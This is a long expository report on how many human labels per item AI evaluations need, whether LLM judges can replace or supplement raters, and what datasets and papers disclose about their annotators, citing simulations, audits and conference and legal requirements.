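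Researchers earlier debated the same choice for training data. According to Dorner and Hardt, Sheng and colleagues (2008) found that when labels were very noisy, certain learning methods did better with many labels per item than with single labels on more items. Lin and colleagues (2014) found that the benefit of relabelling depends on the subject and on the learning method's settings. Both studies concern how well a model learns, not how reliably a test ranks two finished models.

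### The case for many labels

Dorner and Hardt count only whether a model matches the majority answer. A company might instead want a model that reflects how opinion is divided, and score it with a distribution-sensitive metric, which compares the model with the full spread of human labels. Testing every combination of N and K on real people would be too expensive, so researchers have mostly studied these metrics with a simulator.

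Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) built the original version of the program for *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. For each of N artificial items, it draws an average rating and a spread, then draws K "human" ratings around that average. Model A's ratings come from the same distribution, so A is as good as a model can be. Model B's come from a distribution whose average is slightly too high or too low. The program scores both models against the human ratings and records A's lead over B.

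The program then mixes the two models' ratings for each item and draws new ratings for both from the mixture, so any lead in the new ratings is due to chance. It repeats this thousands of times and calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of repetitions in which the chance lead is at least as large as A's real lead. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Since A really is better, a sensitive test set should give a p-value close to zero.

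Wein and colleagues ran the simulator with 1,000 items and five ratings per item. When the two models were similar, methods that used only one of the five ratings generally estimated the p-value less accurately.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the simulator to seven real datasets and varied both the number of items (N) and the number of raters per item (K). One metric was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating for an item and the mean human rating. With 1,000 items, separating the two models on this metric took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels in total. More labels are needed when model B is only slightly worse. With a fixed budget, it was better to have fewer items and more raters, in some cases as many as 100 per item.

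The results were different for a metric that counts the items on which each model is closer to the human average. Suppose model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12. If new raters change A's error to 0.11, the mean absolute error changes, but A is still closer, so the count stays the same. Adding raters therefore does less to stabilize the count, and the money is better spent on more items.

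For *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues adapted the simulator to labels that are categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe". They compared accuracy, which checks whether the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer, with total variation. Total variation takes the difference between the human share and the model's share for each possible answer, then adds up these differences. The 2025 preprint gives the smallest budget at which each metric separated the models, and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget:

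| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Toxicity ratings by Kumar and colleagues | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

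The published version, from March 2026, has the same main findings. For accuracy, one or two labels per item were best except when there were 12 possible answers. That exception fits Dorner and Hardt's suspicion that several labels may help outside yes-or-no tasks. For total variation, the best number of labels per item was at least 40 in every dataset.

These values of K are not practical recommendations. On DICES, 500 labels with 80 per item cover only six conversations. For the tweets with 12 possible answers, 250 labels with 240 per item cover a single tweet. One tweet is enough in the simulation because model B's errors are spread over every item. Real models do well on some items and badly on others, so comparing them requires more items, however many people label each one.

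The best K also depends on the criterion. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best K for total variation fell from 80 to 7 on DICES and from 120 to 5 on the toxicity ratings.

Another of their analyses shows directly how often the better model won. It used the toxicity ratings, a budget of 2,500 labels and a smaller difference between the models:

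| Labels per comment | Comments | Better model wins on accuracy | Better model wins on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

For accuracy, every increase in K makes the test worse. Many of the remaining cases were probably ties, since two models can easily get the same score on ten comments. For total variation, 250 labels per comment are hardly better than one, and every value of K between them in the table is worse than both. These results support collecting many labels much less strongly than the paper does when it concludes that raising K is often more effective than raising N.

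Accuracy falls behind partly because the simulated models also answer K times per item. If model B makes scattered mistakes, the most common of its 250 answers will usually still be correct, so those mistakes don't affect the result. A real filter that gives one fixed answer per reply would not get this benefit. A company can get extra answers from a chatbot almost for free, but human labels are expensive. Because the simulations increase both together, they don't show how much of the benefit of a larger K comes from the human labels.

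### When the same raters label many items

These simulations treated every label as if it came from a different person. In the follow-up of May 2026 that kept batches of raters together, Pandita and colleagues drew from the real labels instead of fitting a distribution to them. The smallest budgets that separated the ideal model from the one with 30% of its answers scrambled, with and without tracking who gave which label, were:

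| Dataset | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratings, raters not tracked | 500 labels (K = 1) | 500 labels (K = 9) |
| Toxicity ratings, raters tracked | 2,500 labels (K = 1) | 1,000 labels (K = 20) |
| DICES, raters not tracked | 5,000 labels (K = 40) | 1,000 labels (K = 40) |
| DICES, raters tracked | 5,000 labels (K = 40) | 1,000 labels (K = 100) |
| D3CODE, raters not tracked | 10,000 labels (K = 100) | 1,000 labels (K = 100) |

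Tracking raters raised the budgets on the toxicity ratings, but one label per comment was still the best choice for accuracy. On DICES, the budgets stayed the same but the evidence was weaker, and measuring by mean absolute error required more raters per conversation.

Accuracy no longer favoured single labels on DICES or D3CODE. This seems to contradict *Forest vs Tree* and the theorem, but the theorem compares only models that give one fixed answer per item, so it does not cover this case. In the simulation, even the ideal model answers like a randomly chosen rater when K is 1, so it often misses the label on a contested conversation. With 40 answers, it nearly always matches the majority view. This may explain why a larger K helped on datasets with a lot of disagreement.

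Distribution-sensitive metrics had a larger advantage when the models were more alike. On DICES, with raters tracked and 20% of the second model's answers scrambled, mean absolute error separated the models with 2,500 labels, while accuracy did not separate them even with 50,000. If a company cares about the spread of opinion, changing the metric may therefore help more than buying more labels.

None of these studies compared real models. Pandita and colleagues also did not test their recommendations on newly collected labels, because their laboratory could not afford enough of them. Existing datasets have too few labels per item to check the larger values of K. The toxicity ratings include only five labels per comment, and D3CODE about 24, so the follow-up could reach 100 only by reusing labels. Homan and colleagues had to assume a shape for the distribution of ratings on each item, because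 no dataset had enough labels per item to check it.

### A reply that splits opinion 70 to 30

The choice of metric can change the ranking. Suppose 70% of the pool would call a reply unsafe and 30% would call it safe. One model predicts exactly this split, and another predicts that 100% of people would call the reply unsafe. The first model describes opinion better, but both get the same accuracy score because both favour "unsafe".

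Scoring the two models against a single label by absolute distance, which adds up the differences for the two answers as total variation does, favours the worse model. If the label is "unsafe", the 70/30 model's error is |0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0| = 0.6. If the label is "safe", the error is |0.7 − 0| + |0.3 − 1| = 1.4. The average is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.84. The 100/0 model has no error when the label is "unsafe" and an error of 2 when it is "safe", so its average is 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. Labelling thousands of similar replies once each would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

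With many labels, the human shares settle at 70% and 30%. The error of the 70/30 model then falls to 0, while that of the 100/0 model stays at 0.60. If the score uses squared differences instead, the ranking is correct from the first label:

| Labels per reply | Absolute distance, 70/30 model | Absolute distance, 100/0 model | Squared error, 70/30 model | Squared error, 100/0 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
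| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.18 |

Two labels are enough here only because the 100/0 model is so far off. With five labels per reply, the correct 70/30 model still scores slightly worse than a model that predicts 80/20 (0.35 against 0.33). This is partly because five labels can split exactly 80/20 but never 70/30.

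Absolute distance fails with one label because it rewards a model for betting everything on the most likely answer. Squared error does not have this problem:

average squared error = squared distance from the true split + (chance that two raters disagree) / K

Two raters disagree about this reply 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With one label, this adds 0.42 to each model's error, so the difference between the errors is 0.18 for any K. If the replies are all alike, the random error in that difference depends only on the total number of labels. Real replies differ, and labeling new ones reveals more about how each model behaves, so when replies are cheap, labeling each one once is again best.

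Single labels still don't show how far a model is from perfect, because a squared error of 0.42 could come from an ideal model on contested replies or a poor model on easy ones. If a random subset of replies gets a second label, the share of label pairs that disagree estimates the part of the error that no model can avoid. Subtracting that share from the total leaves the model's own error.

The example explains why absolute distance needs many labels, but it doesn't explain the exact values of K in the simulations, because the models there never predict a 70/30 split outright. It suggests that some of the need for 80 or more raters comes from the metric. A team can do without those extra raters if its models predict probabilities and it only needs to know which model is better.

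A team may also need to estimate opinion on every item in a fixed collection. In the panel forecasts of *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, spreading labels evenly over all the items beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 comparisons, significantly in 14, because items without labels are hard to forecast. For this purpose, adding raters per item makes sense once every item has at least one label.

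As a starting point for a pilot, and assuming that the rater pool represents the right people, the evidence supports roughly these choices:

| Aim of the evaluation | Labels per item |
|---|---|
| Find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers when items are cheap | 1 |
| Do the same when an item costs as much as several labels | 3 or more |
| Rank systems by experts' average scores | 1, with the same expert scoring every system on an item |
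| Estimate a classifier's true accuracy | 1, plus a second label on a random subset |
| Compare predicted probabilities by squared error | 1, plus a second label on a random subset to see how far each model is from perfect |
| Compare models with the spread of opinion by absolute distance | Dozens, and possibly 100 |
| Describe how opinion is divided on each item | 20 or more |

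## Can language models replace some of the human raters?

A language model used to label items is called an LLM judge, and it costs a tiny fraction of what an expert charges. The most accurate setup in Soumik's *Judging the Judges* reached 71% agreement at about $0.001 per judgement. At that price, the 5,000 labels for a thousand chatbot replies would cost $5, while paying people at typical AI-training rates would cost thousands of dollars. Even a team without the budget for 20 human raters per item could easily collect 20 answers from a model.

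### Why twenty answers from one model are not twenty raters

A model's label has the same four parts as a person's, and asking the same model again averages out only the momentary error.

Suppose a model labels the advice about a second sleeping tablet "safe" 95% of the time. Asking it 20 times will produce about 19 "safe" labels, whether 5% or 60% of people would object. If the errors in a model's repeated answers have a correlation of 0.8, the answers together provide no more information than 1.25 independent raters, however many answers are collected.

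Repeated answers from the same judge are still useful for checking how stable its scores are. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommended this check in October 2026 in its guidance on auditing LLM judges. Large differences between runs suggest that the scoring instructions are too vague, but a judge can also give consistent scores that are wrong.

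Using several different models helps more, but they may share mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But two accurate judges will also agree often, so a team needs some human labels to find out whether judges make the same errors.

Human labels can reduce error more than extra models do. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* compared panels of up to 14 models with a statistical correction based on human-labelled data. With five human-labelled datasets, the correction reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best 14-model panel.

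Some known biases also favour particular systems. *Play Favorites* (2025) used more than 5,000 answers with expert labels to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers and those of related models higher than the quality justified. Soumik found that most judges preferred formatted text to plain text. Several also favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. These are older models, and a newer judge may have different biases, so each judge needs its own check.

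### Testing a model against the raters it would replace

A model's high agreement with the majority label is hard to interpret, because human raters don't always match the majority either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with individual raters. It recommends using at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose raters A, B and C and a model have each labelled 100 replies. The test first leaves out A and checks whether A or the model better matches B and C. On 80 replies, A and the model gave the same label, so they tie. On six more, A and the model differ, but so do B and C, so they tie again. On the last 14, B and C both agree with A on eight and with the model on six. The model therefore did at least as well as A on 92% of the replies, and A did at least as well as the model on 94%.

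A's share is slightly higher than the model's, but A costs more, so the test subtracts an allowance from A's share. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. If A is a crowdworker, A's share falls from 94% to 84%. A t-test then checks whether the model's 92% exceeds 84% by more than chance would explain. Here the p-value is about 0.02, so the model wins, though it would not have won without the allowance.

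The researchers repeat this with B left out, then C, and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

They tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, although only four of the models could process images. Without examples in the prompt, the results were:

| Task | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
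| Opinions about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
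| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in 14 of 22 comparisons with crowdworkers. They passed in only 2 of 18 with experts, whose labels cost more, despite the larger allowance for experts. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not be the only reason for the gap.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass the test on summaries. No model passed it on chatbot conversations, the task closest to ranking AI systems. That dataset had only 120 items with about two labels each, so leaving out one rater usually left a single label for comparison. This made the comparison noisy and a win hard to prove.

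With an allowance of 0.2, the model could win, given enough items, even if an expert clearly beat it on 25 of every 100 items and lost on only six. This may be acceptable for sorting restaurant reviews but not for checking medical advice. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the model to beat more than half of the raters when the stakes are high, but a smaller allowance would address the problem more directly.

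They also prove that, when the labels are categories, a model that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect score. If four laypeople and a nurse label the tablet advice and the nurse disagrees with the others, a model that gives the same label as the laypeople does well.

### Newer models and group views

In November 2026, Calderon's team and others published a successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), for datasets in which different people label different items. The test draws three human labels per item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and recalculates alpha. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if the test can rule out an increase of more than 10% in disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha. For example, if three humans have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must stay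 above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 cases. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each case raised this to 95, though some of the gain comes from having several attempts on the same data. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. No model using step-by-step reasoning passed on the hate-speech comments that Kennedy and colleagues collected.

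One dataset, made up of photographs of objects and animals, had correct answers to check the test against. Human raters were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when items have one right answer.

A pass means less when the human raters disagree with one another. In simulations, even a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test below 0.2. Humans and models may also choose differently between two reasonable answers, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out, so a mismatch does not always mean that the model is wrong.

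On the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES, four models passed against the whole pool of raters with their best prompts. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three models failed in the Latinx group. With 13 tests per model, an occasional failure could be chance, and the three failures are not independent because they rest on the same human labels. Even so, a company that wants to represent every group cannot rely on a pass against the whole pool.

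### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A judge that is usually right can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge labels 80% of replies correctly, and its labels are used to score two filters. Filter A gets all of those replies right and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. Filter B gets all of them right and three quarters of the rest, for 95%. When a filter is right and the judge is wrong, the filter is marked wrong, so A scores 90% and B scores 85%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no labels when the models are right wherever the judge is and also correct some of its errors.

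Many evaluation pipelines nevertheless treat a judge's labels as the truth, or just combine several prompts or repeated answers, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses a small human sample to estimate the judge's bias and remove it:

estimate = average machine label on the unchecked items + average of (human label − machine label) on the checked items

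Suppose a language model judge labels 18% of 10,000 chatbot replies unsafe. On another 200 replies, chosen at random, people label 25% unsafe and the judge labels 17% unsafe. The judge is 8 points too lenient, and adding those 8 points to 18% gives a corrected estimate of 26%. If the judge and the people disagree on 12% of the 200 replies, the typical error of this estimate is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 points for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 320 human labels.

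The saving can disappear when the chatbot improves, even if the judge agrees with humans as often as before. Suppose a newer chatbot gives safe replies 90% of the time, and the judge again disagrees with humans on 12% of replies, half in each direction. The corrected estimate now has a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.1 points from the human labels alone. A refined method gives the judge's labels less weight when they are uninformative. With this method, the 200 human labels give about the same precision as 225 would without the judge.

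### The limit on the savings

How much a judge helps depends on the correlation ρ between its scores and the human scores. With unlimited machine labels, the refined method makes each human label worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human score no more often than the tested model succeeds. In that case, each human label is worth at most two used alone, however many machine labels the company adds.

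For example, suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe and the judge is wrong about 10% of replies. At best, the judge flags every unsafe reply and an equal number of safe ones, so half of its flags are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 200 human labels are worth at most 360, a factor of 1.8. If unsafe replies and the judge's errors both become rarer but stay equally common, this factor approaches two.

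The limit applies under these conditions:

- The human score is yes or no, and the judge matches it at least half the time.
- The judge makes at least as many errors as the tested model has failures.
- People label a random sample of the items.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the two sets of scores, without modelling which items are hard.

Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, but only for prediction-powered inference. Choosing the human sample more cleverly may help somewhat, but in their experiments the gain rarely exceeded a factor of two when testing strong models.

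If a judge makes half as many errors as the tested model has failures, each human label could be as useful as up to four labels without the judge. Such a judge is most plausible when checking an answer is easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. It is harder to get in safety evaluation. If a chatbot is safe 99% of the time, a judge that is right 98% of the time makes twice as many errors as the chatbot has failures, so the limit still applies.

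In practice, the savings were usually smaller. On a multiple-choice benchmark and on chatbot comparisons, the savings from yes-or-no judges stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age. A better judge saves more only if its errors become rarer relative to the failures of the models it tests.

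Noise in the human labels also limits how much an LLM judge can help. Suppose a team estimates the pool's average opinion from one label per item, and a single label has a reliability of 0.3. No judge can predict the other 70% of the variation from the item, so even a perfect judge makes each human label worth at most 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 labels. LLM judges therefore save the fewest human labels on the subjective tasks where teams most want extra raters.

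### Can a model imitate raters of a given background?

A model might be more useful if it could answer as different people would. To test this, researchers describe a rater in the prompt and compare the model's answer with that rater's own label. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the traits recorded in five datasets, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, except for emotions, where they used accuracy:

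| Task | Models that did best with some description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4 of 5 | Mistral rose from 0.276 to 0.323 with LGBTQ+ status and politics |
| Sentiment | 3 of 5 | Llama did best with gender alone |
| Politeness | 1 of 5 | Llama fell from 0.349 to 0.252 with race |
| Offensiveness | 2 of 5 | Qwen did best with race alone |
| Emotion | 3 of 5 | Mistral's accuracy rose by 12.9 points with age |

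These counts overstate how well the method works. The toxicity data record eight traits, which gives 255 possible combinations, and the best of 255 prompts will often beat a single prompt without traits by luck. Longer descriptions generally made the results worse, and the prompt with all eight traits was never the best on toxicity, so a team can't assume that a more detailed profile produces a more realistic rater.

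In the 2025 study of sexist tweets, Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and two smaller models descriptions based on 56 demographic combinations. The descriptions often failed to bring the models' labels closer to human ones and sometimes made them less accurate. Using larger models did not solve the problem.

This is unsurprising, since demographic traits explain only a few percent of the disagreement between raters. Giving one model twenty descriptions also doesn't create twenty independent raters, because every answer still reflects that model's mistakes.

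### When human raters use models themselves

All of these checks rely on the human labels coming from people. A rater paid per item can save time by pasting the item into a chatbot and submitting its answer. A "safe" copied from a chatbot looks the same as a "safe" the rater chose, so this is hard to detect from the labels alone.

Pasting would also make the data look better. In the earlier example, where opinion split 80 to 20 on every reply, two honest raters agreed 68% of the time, for a kappa of 0.36. If 30% of the labels come from one model that always gives the majority answer, agreement rises to 76% and kappa to 0.52, even though fewer people have given their own opinion. The same model's agreement with a single supposedly human label would rise from 80% to 86%, because the test would partly compare the model with itself.

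The harm is greater where the model is wrong. If it labels the tablet advice safe, every rater who pastes its answer repeats that mistake. A company can include some items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong and look for raters who make the same errors. Honest raters may make some of those errors too, so one matching error is weak evidence, but matching errors on most of these items are a good reason to ask the rater for an explanation.

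## What should a dataset record about its raters, and what do datasets record?

A file of gold labels looks the same whether the raters read each item carefully, pasted it into a chatbot or all misunderstood the word "unsafe". To tell these cases apart, a reader needs a record of how the team collected the labels. Each detail in the record helps to expose a different error:

| Detail | Error a reader can detect |
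|---|---|
| Raters' backgrounds | A pool that leaves out people the evaluation should represent |
| Recruitment and screening | A pool skewed by who signed up, or by a quiz that removed dissenters |
| Pay and time per label | Raters who had too little time to read the items |
| Full instructions and examples | A definition that every rater could take too narrowly |
| Labels per item | Gold labels that a new panel could easily reverse |
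| Rule for combining labels | A large minority hidden by a majority vote, or an arbitrary way of settling ties |
| Agreement, with the name of the coefficient | Labels that are little better than chance |
| A lasting code for each rater | One harsh or careless person behind a result, and margins of error that are too narrow |

Some of these checks take only simple arithmetic. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that three students gave 10,800 labels in total, each working about six hours for a $75 gift card. That comes to about six seconds per label and $12.50 an hour. Six seconds may be enough to check whether a short answer matches the correct one, as these students did, but it would not be enough to grade a medical consultation. The pay was below California's minimum wage but was the most the students' department allowed.

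A dataset should also record who labelled which items. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a safety dataset, sorted its uncertain prompts by the average probability that a set of models had given them, divided the range into six bands, and assigned one band to each of six students. Each student therefore labelled different prompts, so a reader cannot tell from these labels whether a student was strict or had a worse batch of prompts. All six students had labelled the same 30 pilot prompts, which allows a rough comparison of their strictness, but the guidelines were not final until after that pilot.

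### What the main proposals ask for

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 as short descriptions to accompany collections of text. In the same year, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which cover any dataset from its purpose to its maintenance. Díaz and colleagues designed CrowdWorkSheets (2022) specifically for labelling by crowdworkers. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, asked teams to publish the labels themselves in more detail. The four proposals ask for different things:

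| | Backgrounds | Recruitment and pay | Instructions | Individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Age, gender, ethnicity, first language, social class, training | No set question | Backgrounds of the people who wrote them | No set question |
| Datasheets | No set question | Who did the work and what they earned | No set question | Whether the raw data still exist |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Whether they affected who was chosen | Platform and pay | Choice of wording and checks for clarity | How they relate to the published labels |
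| Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021) | Publish where relevant | How the team chose raters and assigned items | No set question | Publish them |

A team could complete a datasheet without revealing that all the raters were men. A data statement would reveal this, but not that the raters earned $2 an hour. CrowdWorkSheets are the most thorough of the three forms, but they take the most writing, and the answers are hard to compare between datasets.

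Individual labels let a reader check the team's summary, but they don't show whose views they represent. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 survey by Frenda and colleagues, which found that only a few datasets with individual labels included information about the raters' identities. More datasets that include it have appeared since.

### What conferences and the law require

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, introduced a checklist for authors in 2022. It covers instructions, recruitment, pay and raters' basic demographics. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks for the full instructions and pay details, but only for crowdsourcing and research with human subjects.

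Authors therefore have to decide whether the checklist question applies to their own raters. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding software bugs, used people to label its items and assess the models' answers, but it answers "not applicable" because it did not use crowdworkers or recruit participants. *A³Bench* (2026), a video benchmark, answers "yes", though its justification covers the instructions and not pay. The checklist also has little force, since NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

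NeurIPS now requires every dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets Track to include "Responsible AI" information in its Croissant file (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, May 2026). Croissant is a standard format that lets software read a dataset's description. MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains it and released version 1.1 in January 2026 (*Croissant Format Specification*).

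The information NeurIPS requires includes known biases, limitations and an account of the labelling. This account should cover the label categories, instructions, quality checks and, where available, agreement scores. NeurIPS may reject submissions that leave out the required information. In the guidance in its online form, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, NeurIPS also asks for raters' location and language background and, for crowdsourcing, the platform, screening and pay. Authors write all this as free text, so nothing reminds them to give the number of labels per item.

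MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) already has a separate field for the number of labels per item, along with fields for raters' demographics and for the analysis of disagreement, but NeurIPS did not include these fields in its required minimum. If NeurIPS required the number, authors could fill it in within a few seconds. The field would be more useful if it accepted only numbers. It currently accepts any text, so a search for datasets with at least ten labels per item would miss some of them.

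Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems, requires developers to manage how they collect and label data for training, validation and testing, and to examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article does not mention raters' backgrounds, but a careful developer would record them because a biased rater pool can produce biased data.

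These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers will have to show their documentation to the authorities but not to the public, so the Act will do little to inform readers of research benchmarks.

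### What papers report

*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020), the first large check of reporting, found that papers often left out basic details about labelling. It examined 164 papers, mostly preprints about classifying tweets. Of the 74 for which new human labels were collected, 24% gave no information about who the raters were, and 46% did not make clear whether more than one person had labelled the same item. None of the 11 papers that used crowdworkers mentioned pay.

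Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, carried out a much larger audit. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers at ACL conferences and in related publications. On a sample that people had checked, the model matched the agreed answers 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. The share of tasks for which papers reported each detail was:

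| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per item | 69% | 63% |
| Total number of raters | 49% | 68% |
| An agreement measure | 34% | 42% |
| Full guidelines | 20% | 40% |
| Whether raters were paid | 37% | 63% |
| Exact rate of pay | 18% | 32% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
| Country of residence | 12% | 15% |
| Gender | 1% | 8% |
| Age | 1% | 7% |

Reporting of most details became more common, but reporting of the number of labels per item became less common. More than a third of recent tasks omit this number, which readers need to judge how easily a gold label could flip. The figures for how often agreement is reported look worse than they are, because agreement does not apply to tasks with a single rater or tasks in which people write text. But the researchers selected papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", so reporting may be worse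 in papers that give their raters less prominence.

ACL introduced its checklist in 2022, but the table is not evidence that it improved reporting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details reported. The average score was already rising before 2022, and it rose more slowly afterwards. The checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading. NeurIPS had also introduced a similar checklist a year earlier, so comparing scores from before and after 2022 cannot isolate the effect of the ACL checklist.

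Papers that used raters to evaluate a model's output consistently reported less detail than papers that used them to build a dataset. Authors may expect others to reuse a new dataset but see a human evaluation as a single result in a table, even though that result is often the main evidence that a new model is better. Missing details prevent readers from judging whether the work was done well, though, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out, they don't show that it was done poorly.

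### Sixteen men and seventeen described individuals

*Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more about its raters than most dataset papers do. Its benchmark sorts prompts and chatbot replies into 15 categories, such as hateful content and health misinformation. The 16 raters were all men from the same country, with university affiliations and training in machine learning, and most were not native English speakers. Ten people labelled each validation and test item, and a majority vote decided which categories applied.

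Kou and colleagues consider gender unlikely to affect the labels because they regard the task as objective. Earlier research gives this some support, since most studies found no clear overall gap between men and women. But the categories include hateful and adult content, and the pool has no women, so nobody can check whether gender affected the labels. The raters' shared country is a greater concern, given the regional differences in D3CODE. The demographic table does not name the country, so readers can't guess which way the labels might lean.

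The disclosure also leaves the raters' pay unclear. The recruitment form mentions sessions of about 60 minutes and $100 for completing the task. Six raters labelled the training items and ten labelled the rest, which adds up to 16, so the same ten men probably labelled every validation and test item. There were 10,000 of these according to the dataset table and 15,063 according to the text. At ten seconds each, 10,000 items would take nearly 28 hours, which would make the pay $3.60 an hour. To finish them in one 60-minute session, a rater would have had about a third of a second per item. Perhaps the men received $100 for each of many sessions.

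Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) gave much more detail in *ToxiREX*. Their test set has almost 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, with three raters per comment. They published all 25 questions that the raters answered, and described each of the 17 raters by age band, gender, country, native language, politics, religion, sexuality and experience of toxic language.

This detail lets a reader correct the paper's abstract, which describes the raters as native speakers. The three people who labelled the English comments list Dutch, Persian and Russian as their native languages. The table also helps a reader interpret the agreement figures. The Turkish raters agreed most about which comments were toxic, with a kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.32 to 0.53 for the other languages. All three Turkish raters were male undergraduates aged 18 to 24 studying artificial intelligence. Their similarity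 may have raised their agreement, although the Turkish comments may also have been clearer.

Some of the categories are hard to compare between countries. Several raters describe their politics as "liberal", which means left of centre in the United States but usually refers to the pro-business right in the Netherlands. Ethnicity is even harder to compare. Kunilovskaya and colleagues praise a 2023 dataset by Haber and colleagues for its thorough reporting. Its 14 raters, mostly from Indonesia, described their ethnicity in their own words, and their answers included Malay, Gorontalo, Minang and Javanese. An American form would have put nearly all of them under "Asian". But no more than two raters gave the same answer, so the answers are too detailed for comparing groups. A team working in several countries can use each country's categories for ethnicity, and compare countries only on simpler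 facts such as age and first language.

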